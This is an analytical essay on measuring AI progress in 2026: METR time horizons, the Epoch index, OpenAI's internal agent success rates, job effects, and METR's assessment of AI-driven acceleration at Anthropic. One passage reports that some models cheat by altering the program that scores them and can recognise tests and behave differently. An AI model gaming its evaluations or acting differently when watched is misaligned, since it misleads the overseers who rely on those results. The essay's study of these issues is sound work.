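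The index and the time horizon agree fairly well. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or about every four months. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because forecasters derived the rule from models METR had already tested.

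The same progress looks different on the two charts. The ECI has risen in a straight line since 2024, while the time horizon has grown exponentially. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale of AI ability on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. If so, whether AI is "improving exponentially" depends on the measure used. A change in the slope of one measure is easier to interpret because the unit stays the same. Both measures became steeper in 2024.

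### What reasoning training added

The timing suggests that reasoning models are one cause of the improvement, since OpenAI released its first, o1, in 2024. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the gains of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs. Between January and October of that year, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%, and the best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% to 25%.

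Mowshowitz similarly attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to what the company did after pretraining, including the switch to reasoning. He bases this on the long flat stretch in its pretraining loss.

Reasoning training works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration and found it on three, all of which focus on programming and mathematics. The exception was WeirdML, which asks models to write code for unusual machine-learning problems without external tools. Epoch suggests that companies haven't focused their recent training on that kind of setup. It also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The acceleration is well established for code and mathematics, but Epoch warns that it may be weaker in fields where answers are harder to check.

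There was good reason to expect the faster rate to be temporary. While reasoning training used only a small share of a company's computing power, the company could quickly multiply the amount devoted to it. Once that share is large, the amount can grow only as fast as the company's total. So far, METR's and Epoch's figures for late 2026 show little sign of a slowdown. This may be partly because OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again in 2026, just as the easy gains from reasoning training might have been running out.

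### Whether any single model stands out

GPT-4 has a stronger claim than most models to being a sudden advance. METR puts GPT-3.5's time horizon at about 30 seconds, and GPT-4's was eight times as long. An increase that large would take 21 months if horizons doubled every seven months. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, although the true gap was longer because the underlying GPT-3.5 model was older than ChatGPT. GPT-4 then led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year, compared with about seven weeks for later leaders.

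Someone who followed AI casually in 2023 therefore saw one large improvement and then a long pause. Since then, the improvements have been small and frequent. At 14 ECI points a year, models gain about two points every seven weeks, which by Naam's rule lengthens the tasks they can do by around 30%. Few users would notice that difference from one model to the next, but over a year these gains make the tasks about seven times as long.

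o1 is the other early candidate. On Anthropic's version of the index it scored 142.5, against 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet about six months before. At the rate of progress before 2024, that gain would have taken about a year and a half. By AI Impacts' measure, GPT-4 and o1 would each count as a jump of a year or two at most, far short of a century.

Claude Mythos Preview caused the most argument in 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support a case that Mythos was a one-time jump, with the same rate of progress before and after, though he had always doubted it. After a one-time jump, later models would stay the same distance above the old trend, whereas a faster rate of progress would take them further and further above it. One new model can't show which has happened, but Mowshowitz thinks the models Anthropic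 had not yet released show that progress has sped up.

METR's measurements can't show whether Mythos was a sudden jump, because it was too strong for the tasks. Its result of "at least 16 hours" could mean either a small or a very large improvement on Opus 4.6's 12 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was itself so uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, that even a threefold jump could fall within the error. Epoch has less of this problem because it can add harder benchmarks, and it still describes the best public scores since September 2024 with one straight line. That is reasonable evidence against a large break at Mythos in overall capability, though a jump in a single skill, such as finding security holes, might not show up in the average.

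### How far to trust the time horizon

The Indian Express reported in April 2026 that METR's chart had become an obsession among AI researchers and investors. The chart has also attracted harsh criticism. Nathan Witkin's January essay called the evaluation "a hair’s breadth from being totally useless" and made most of the objections that others repeat.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin focuses on the people METR timed. METR recruited them mostly through its employees' professional contacts, and the main group of 97 tasks had 286 successful timings, or about three per task. Witkin also objects that METR paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work. METR also offered large bonuses for finishing quickly, so the incentives were mixed, but about three people per task, drawn mostly from one network, are clearly a poor sample of programmers.

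How much this matters depends on whether the error changes with task length. If METR's people took twice as long as typical programmers on everything, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis that allows for uncertainty in the human times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a consistent error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

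METR also ignores failed human attempts. Someone who gives up on a task after six hours would presumably have needed longer, so leaving out these attempts makes the task look shorter than it is. Including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible error that would alter the doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest programmers, their quick times would make the long tasks look too short, and the real trend would be steeper than METR's.

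METR says its task times are probably too long for experts who already know the project. It compares its testers to new hires or freelancers, who have to learn the project first. So when an agent has a two-hour horizon, an experienced employee might do the same work in much less than two hours.

A shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem for the recent trend. To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes. Once a model can do most of the hardest ones, the results put almost no upper limit on the estimate. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy," and his colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March, and the estimate is now 12 hours.

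The November suite should reduce this problem, but METR had to estimate how long the longest new tasks would take people. Being off by the same factor on every task would have little effect on the doubling time, but if METR tended to overestimate the longest tasks most, the true doubling time would be longer than 3.6 months.

Contamination could also affect the trend. Witkin estimates that about a third of the tasks in the main group have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Other tasks may be public without solutions. Newer models have had more chances to see this public material. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete over METR's results, so they have a reason to train for this kind of task.

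Some models cheat more directly, for instance by altering the program that scores them. METR uses both AI and people to search its records of each run for signs of cheating. Human reviewers then decide whether to change the score, but they can correct only for the cheating that is found. The newest models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, which could make METR's estimates too high or too low.

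The most common objection is that the tasks are too tidy. They have clear instructions, a program marks them, and a single mistake is seldom penalized. METR rated its longer tasks for "messiness" on a scale of 0 to 16. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that they averaged 3.2 and that none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Witkin notes that no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of METR's tasks.

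METR accepts most of this. It says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate an eight-hour working day, and that agents do considerably worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. But it defends the trend, because performance in the original study improved in a similar way on tidier and messier tasks, and later work found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting levels. This is a fair reply to the claim that the growth is an illusion, but it doesn't establish how long a task an agent can handle in an ordinary job. Naam finds much shorter horizons for such work in the AI companies' own records.

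### What the trend can settle between the views

The rate of improvement is evidence against the prediction that progress would stall. In the year after Marcus said that scaling was fading, the best models' horizon grew roughly tenfold. But the rate isn't evidence against the strongest part of the missing-ingredient view. METR designs its tasks to need no earlier experience, so that they are fair to people and machines new to them. A model's inability to learn on the job therefore doesn't lower its score. The tasks also involve no physical objects, so they can't test LeCun's claim.

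A time horizon of a working week would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view only if firms could hand over week-long jobs soon after a model could do them. METR's tests don't measure this, because they end when a program accepts the result.

The trend can't show when AGI arrives, because nothing special happens on either chart at the human level. The measurements don't determine which horizon should be the threshold, whether four minutes or a year, so someone has to choose it.

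The continuous-and-fast view fits these results best, since improvement has been steep and no single model since GPT-4 stands far above the trend. But people who hold this view disagree about whether growth will stay exponential or accelerate, with each doubling taking less time than the last. METR compared the two patterns in March 2025 and found that a steady exponential fit better. The faster rate since then could be the start of that acceleration, or a one-time shift to a steeper exponential when reasoning training arrived.

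More data will not quickly distinguish a constant doubling time from a shrinking one. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, four more doublings would take a little over 14 months. If the first took 3.6 months and each one after that took 20% less time than the one before, four would take between 10 and 11 months. By then the two trends would differ by only about one doubling, while METR's range for Opus 4.6 spanned nearly four.

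## Whether test results carry over to real work

Since September 2026, OpenAI has published figures on how often AI agents complete the tasks its own researchers give them. If agents could already do long jobs reliably anywhere, it would probably be at OpenAI. The figures show rapid improvement, but also far more failures than one would expect from METR's time horizons.

### OpenAI's success rates

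OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from 18 November 2026, gives these estimates of how often agents finish a research task on their own:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Nobody times a person on a task that an agent has already done, so OpenAI has to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded. An earlier OpenAI post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), describes the first version of the method. An AI agent judged whether past tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would take, leaving out those with an uncertain outcome. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI updated the method for November, so figures from the two posts may not be comparable.

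Leaving out uncertain outcomes may make the agents look more successful than they are. It is usually clear whether a bug fix worked, but it can take weeks to learn whether a suggested experiment was worth running. If agents are worse at tasks like suggesting experiments, and the outcomes of those tasks are more often uncertain, the true success rate is lower than the published one.

In the September data, people had also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November rates are for tasks that agents completed without help, a stricter standard and closer to what people mean by automation.

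Part of the rise since March may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the researchers changed which tasks they delegated. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of one kind of task and 25% of another, and never improves. If the easier kind goes from a fifth of its work to three-fifths, its overall success rate rises from 36% to 58%. But researchers who trust agents more may also give them harder work. OpenAI found in September that the researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which would hide some of the models' improvement.

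Success depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI published three of the rates below, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports the other two:

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
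| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Agents did worst on inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users, even though models do best at programming on benchmarks. One likely reason is that this code has to fit into a large existing system, whereas a benchmark problem usually comes with everything the model needs. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that work an agent presents as finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

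OpenAI's researchers still use agents heavily. At the prices OpenAI charges other companies, the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of agent work a day in mid-August, about $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The trade was hypothetical, so the answers are better evidence of the staff's enthusiasm than of the agents' value.

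An agent that fails more than half the time can still save time if its work is quick to check. Suppose a researcher has a three-hour task that takes ten minutes to explain to an agent, and checking the result takes twenty. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the researcher does the whole task after each failure, the average time falls from three hours to about two hours and seven minutes. If checking takes an hour and a half instead, the average rises to about three hours and seventeen minutes.

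Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of human work to consist of directing and checking AI, which is roughly what OpenAI describes. But usage quadrupled in about two months, and diffusion that fast fits the AI Futures Project's argument that the usual delays to adoption are short inside AI laboratories.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used these records to challenge METR's chart and the forecasts based on it. He converted models' ECI scores into 80% time horizons, assuming that the horizon doubles with every five points. He then compared the results with the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside a company.

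For Google, he uses a chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini 4 Argon. It resembles OpenAI's but covers only one period. The last column below multiplies his internal figures by his ratios:

| Company | 80% horizon on internal work | Benchmark estimate is longer by | Implied benchmark horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | 33 times | About 9 hours |
| Google | 9 minutes | 41 times | About 6 hours |

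Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the software the agents used, and the gap would be wider without that adjustment. He estimates that the gap with the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100-fold.

One possible weakness of this comparison is that an ECI score belongs to one model, while a company's staff may use several in the same month, including older or cheaper ones. Comparing their average results with the best model's score would exaggerate the gap, but probably not by much. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points, which is the distance between o1 and GPT-6 Astra. Model choice could explain the whole gap only if OpenAI's researchers were using models from 2024 in October 2026.

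A more serious problem is that the two measures may be based on people who work at different speeds. An expert who knows a project could be as much as ten times faster than the newcomers METR times. If OpenAI and Google estimate how long their own experienced staff would take, a task that METR would call three hours long might count as twenty minutes. Naam correctly replies that the gaps are much larger than tenfold, but dividing them by ten would leave gaps of only about threefold and fourfold. At METR's latest rate of progress, models would close gaps of that size in six to eight months. Ten is the upper end of the estimate, so the remaining gaps are probably larger.

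The choice of an 80% success rate also matters, as a rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates shows. It fits the same kind of curve that METR uses through the two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long:

| OpenAI's internal work | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

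The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than the ones in the data. Still, they are consistent with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's chart or *AI 2027* implied. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which isn't much slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon can grow slowly while the 50% horizon grows quickly because agents improved a lot at long tasks they used to fail but still make mistakes on short ones.

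Whether real work is falling further behind the benchmarks depends on how the agents are used. A researcher who checks every result sees fast improvement, while a company that wants to do without the researcher sees slow improvement. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's capability-reliability gap. It isn't evidence that AI has stopped improving at real work, since the success rate on the longest tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

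OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review. People disagree about what that means. Naam acknowledges that METR and *AI 2027* expected real work to be harder than the tests. He mainly criticizes people who read a benchmark horizon as a forecast of what AI will do in an office. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, for example, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

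### Tasks that a program can't mark

Benchmark tasks differ from everyday work. Lee describes workplace tasks that depend on other tasks and other people, with goals that change along the way. Colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences. Agents in METR's original tasks, for example, never had to coordinate or compete with other agents, and they seldom had to use a limited resource carefully. A researcher deciding which of ten experiments should get the available computing power has to do both.

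METR (2026) warned in a January note that time horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. They are similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models see poorly. METR estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. It also mentioned SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly follow the hours a job takes, and if success doesn't depend on those hours, a time horizon has no clear meaning for these jobs.

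The same note describes a bias in how developers choose benchmark tasks. They mostly pick tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years, because tasks that are already solved, or that every model will fail for a decade, don't help compare models. Benchmarks therefore concentrate on work where AI is about to improve. Employers can't choose tasks this way, so scores can rise quickly while the hardest part of a job stays out of reach.

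METR tried to cover some of this work in its November 2026 suite. Kinniment and colleagues were interested in abilities that matter for automating AI research, and two of their tests required judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true if the bar is a standard for passable work, because an evaluation can be passable without being useful.

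Designing an evaluation is hard to practise because the results take so long to come in. A good evaluation measures something that matters, separates strong models from weak ones and is difficult to cheat on, but the designer may not know whether it does all this until other people have used it for months. Reinforcement learning needs quicker feedback. Models still improved on the task within a year, so judgement isn't beyond the reach of current methods, but nobody knows the rate of improvement. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on work like this to stay difficult to establish. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that the models fell short.

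Eight scientific software projects show the same division. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* covers a report on them by OpenAI and academic partners. Research groups, mostly in biology, used agents to repair or rebuild programs that small teams had written without much time for testing. One new program, RustQC, combined 15 quality-control tools and cut a job on a large dataset from more than 15 hours to about 15 minutes. Another project rewrote STAR, a program of over 20,000 lines that finds where in a genome a short piece of genetic material came from.

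To check the new version of STAR, the team ran it and the original on 10,000 pieces from yeast cells. The two programs gave identical results for 99.815% of the pieces in the simpler format. At that rate, an experiment with 50 million pieces would produce about 92,500 differences, and someone who knows biology would have to decide whether they are harmless. The agents in the eight projects couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, so much of the researchers' effort moved from writing code to verifying it.

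These were successful projects that OpenAI had an interest in publicising, so they can't show how often such work fails. They do show why a large gain on one task may lead to a smaller gain across a whole research project. The parts people still do become the bottleneck, and checking may even take longer than before.

### Productivity and jobs

The most impressive scores on work outside the laboratories come from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark based on 44 occupations that contribute heavily to the US economy. According to Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which take about seven hours on average. Experts then compared AI responses with people's. On a subset of 220 tasks, they rated the response from GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as better than or equal to the person's 83% of the time.

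In that same month, by OpenAI's estimate, agents finished only 13% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its researchers gave them. GDPval covers other occupations, and its judges ask which response is better, while a research task fails if the code doesn't work. But much of the gap between the two results may come from preparation. Before a GDPval task reaches the model, a professional has decided what needs doing and written it down, which in many jobs is a large part of the work.

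Experiments inside companies avoid some of these problems because people use AI on the company's own work. In a randomised trial at Procter & Gamble that Tawil cites, individual employees with AI matched whole teams without it on real product innovation problems. Someone who expects rapid change might conclude that firms could soon need fewer people. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a trial can reassign employees for a day, while a company that wanted to replace its teams would have to reorganise product development.

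In a well-known study, researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere estimated that GPT-4 could speed up more than half the tasks of over 46% of workers. That figure assumes additional software, some of which did not yet exist. Studies like this give an upper limit on what AI could affect, but they don't estimate how long companies will take to build the software or workers to adopt it.

The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is among young workers. In a November 2025 preprint, Stanford researchers found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% since late 2022 relative to other workers. This doesn't mean that 16% of them lost their jobs. If employment in the comparison group had grown by 10%, for instance, theirs would have fallen by about 8%. The researchers found no such decline among older workers or in occupations with little exposure.

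If AI caused the decline, some of its effects can arrive quickly. An employer who stops hiring juniors because the senior staff now use AI doesn't have to redesign the firm or dismiss anyone. The comparison with electricity is weak here, because factory owners gained little from electricity until they changed the whole building. Older workers' employment has stayed stable, though, as slow diffusion would predict.

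A hiring freeze unrelated to AI would produce much the same pattern, because it shuts out people looking for a first job and leaves experienced employees in place. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when US interest rates were rising sharply and a hiring boom at technology companies was ending. Many of the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, are also in the industries that had hired the most. Tawil notes that other reputable researchers dispute whether AI has affected the labour market at all. Economists also disagree about AI's effect on productivity, although Erik Brynjolfsson and Jason Furman argue that it has begun to show up in the national figures.

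Even perfect employment data would not show how fast AI is spreading, because AI can create work as well as replace it. Tawil divides the debate into people who are alarmed, patient or excited. The alarmed, including Amodei, expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade. The patient, including Narayanan and Kapoor, expect gradual change over several decades. The excited, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, expect AI to create more work than it removes. Steady employment could mean that firms have hardly used AI, or that they have used it widely and found other work for people.

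The second possibility depends on how much demand grows when something becomes cheaper, as Tawil's supermarket example shows. If one employee supervising four self-checkout machines replaces four cashiers, productivity rises and three jobs disappear. Cheaper checkouts don't lead people to buy much more food, so the shop has no reason to hire the three back. Demand for software may grow more when it becomes cheaper, in which case programmers could become far more productive without their numbers falling.

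Hiring over the next few years should help show why firms are recruiting fewer young workers. If interest rates and the end of the boom caused the decline, recruitment should recover as borrowing gets cheaper and firms start to grow again. If AI caused it, the decline should continue through a recovery and spread to other occupations as agents become reliable enough to do the work firms now give to beginners.

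## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Automating AI research matters more to the dispute than automating other work, because better models can then speed up work on their successors. Progress could remain continuous but become fast enough to look like a sudden change. METR warns that extreme and risky abilities could emerge suddenly if AI greatly accelerated AI development. Its report is reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

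The most dramatic forecasts of the continuous-and-fast view depend on AI speeding up its own development, and Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that their thesis is more likely to fail if this happens. Automated researchers might also shorten the wait that the missing-ingredient view predicts by finding the new method that LeCun or Marcus thinks is necessary.

### When the loop sustains itself

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable. Others use the phrase for any technology that contributes to its own improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and eight other economists object that this broader definition could describe almost any technology since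 the dawn of humanity.

The economists study a more specific idea that they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In July, two of them wrote for METR (2026) that AI abilities had grown rapidly for five years and that they wanted to know whether to expect an acceleration.

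The economists derive the condition from elasticities, which measure how many per cent one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. A simplified version needs only two numbers. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability multiplies the speed of research by r and the work needed for the next doubling by d. Each doubling then takes d/r times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates by itself only if r is greater than d. In this invented example, r is 1.6 and the first doubling takes a year:

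| Work needed for each new doubling | d/r | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 40% more than for the last | 0.875 | 12, 10.5, 9.2, 8.0 |
| 60% more | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Twice as much | 1.25 | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4 |

Full automation isn't enough for the loop to sustain itself. In the last row, progress would slow down even if AI systems did all the research, because each doubling adds more to the difficulty of research than to its speed. Rapid progress doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself either, because a company in that situation could keep its doublings short by buying chips and hiring people quickly enough.

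*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses another model that compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. In that model, a loop can start to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration, and rising difficulty can later stop it. Companies that share their improvements can also sustain a loop together when none of them could alone.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the most obvious obstacle, the supply of chips. If AI systems doing research could predict which experiments were worth running, they would make more discoveries with the same chips. But most of them would be left waiting for chips if every promising idea needed a large training run.

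In a second feedback loop, better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. However, combined growth can speed up even if each company grows at a constant rate, because the faster-growing companies become a larger share of the total. This explains part of the acceleration, since OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold.

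### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic has published several measures of how much AI contributes to its work. The first four rows below come from its June essay, and the last from a post in September:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Success on the hardest, least-specified coding tasks | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
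| How much faster Claude makes a piece of training code | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |
| Code merged per engineer | 2021–2025 level | 8 times as much (spring 2026) |
| AI research work that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited the figures in the essay, which Anthropic published days after filing to go public. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the last row. People still supervised the work that Claude led.

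The third row covers making a program run faster, which has a clear score, and models do best at tasks of that kind. The fourth row measures the quantity of code, and Anthropic itself says that the figure of eight times as much code almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the real gain, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old (Kwa, 2026). Under standard economic assumptions, every model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total effective output. Others at METR disagree with him. The result depends on how much of research consists of coding. In one common formula, output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 2.8 if coding is half the work, but by only 1.7 if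 it is a quarter.

Anthropic also polls its employees informally on Slack about how much AI helps them. In October, users of its best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In the spring, employees had reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked Anthropic what the survey question was and how long people had spent answering it. Redwood thought that if Anthropic didn't find the survey very meaningful, it should say so or leave the figure out.

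Such answers may be unreliable. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a METR trial from early 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from their own lists. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the trial doesn't measure how they affect programmers now, but it does show that people can be wrong even about whether AI has helped them.

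METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but couldn't get a reliable result. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR’s developer productivity research* that many developers now depend on AI so much that they refused to work without it. If the developers who benefit most are the ones who refuse, a trial of the rest would underestimate the gain. Researchers are losing their best check on self-reported gains, which are getting larger.

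### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic let METR study the question from inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

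Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of the data it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient training had become, computing power used in different areas, headcount, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR calculated that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

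METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. That conclusion is a judgement based on everything METR saw, including evidence it couldn't publish, while the 1.9 is a statistical estimate from test scores. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most, but not all, of the people who worked on the project agreed with the conclusion.

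The change is harder to see in publicly available models. Anthropic had fitted a line through its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months early. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only one point above it. Opus 4.7 was also weaker than Mythos Preview, so these two results alone can't show whether Anthropic's best models were pulling further ahead of the old trend or had made a single jump with Mythos Preview.

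METR was able to add three unreleased models, which the Indian Express lists as Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Their scores are hard to reconcile with a single jump. Including the newest models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5. If Anthropic eventually releases models as strong as these, the public trend should steepen too, several months late. Until then, much of the evidence for a lasting change comes from a few models that outsiders can't test.

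### Why METR credits AI with most of it

Computing power could also explain a doubling in the rate of progress, but only if it had started growing faster. Anthropic was already increasing its training compute before October 2025, and steady growth in compute can explain only steady progress. METR, which had seen the internal figures, was confident that faster compute growth had not caused the acceleration.

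METR had considered a marked acceleration unlikely because it thought diminishing returns would slow research unless some other input grew remarkably fast. AI labour is the obvious candidate for that input, because Anthropic was using far more of it. Employees also told METR that AI was speeding up their research, mostly by assisting people, although there were signs that AI working alone would soon play a larger part.

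From all this, METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It was much less sure of this figure than of the acceleration itself. It thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Readers can't fully follow METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. The cuts included the detailed description of the data and, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them.

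Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He thought publishing what was driving the speedup would give other companies a roadmap. His concern is reasonable if companies can together sustain a loop of AI speeding up its own development by sharing improvements, but secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, as he acknowledged.

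METR says the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the question, because much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

### Objections to METR's inference

METR's estimate depends partly on choices that other analysts might make differently. Across the alternatives it tried, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The figure was 1.4 when METR included every developer's models instead of only Anthropic's. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been greater than its scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Only the first explanation weakens the finding of a twofold acceleration.

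The index also favours tasks that a program or a language model can mark, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. METR lists this among the main ways it could be wrong, along with the possibility that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. METR also says it might have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen again and index scores had sometimes grown less than the models' real-world effects. These are fair reasons to keep the range wide, but they don't show how quickly Anthropic's models are improving at judgement.

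A new training method can also speed up AI progress, without AI doing the research. Reasoning training was probably one cause of the speedup that began in 2024, since in Epoch AI's best fit, scores rise roughly two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for others. Anthropic might have found another such method in late 2025. METR was able to look for one in the internal records, but outsiders can't tell how thoroughly it ruled this out.

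Anthropic's earlier assessment, in its August Risk Report, was more cautious. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The company had lowered its confidence in that assessment because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

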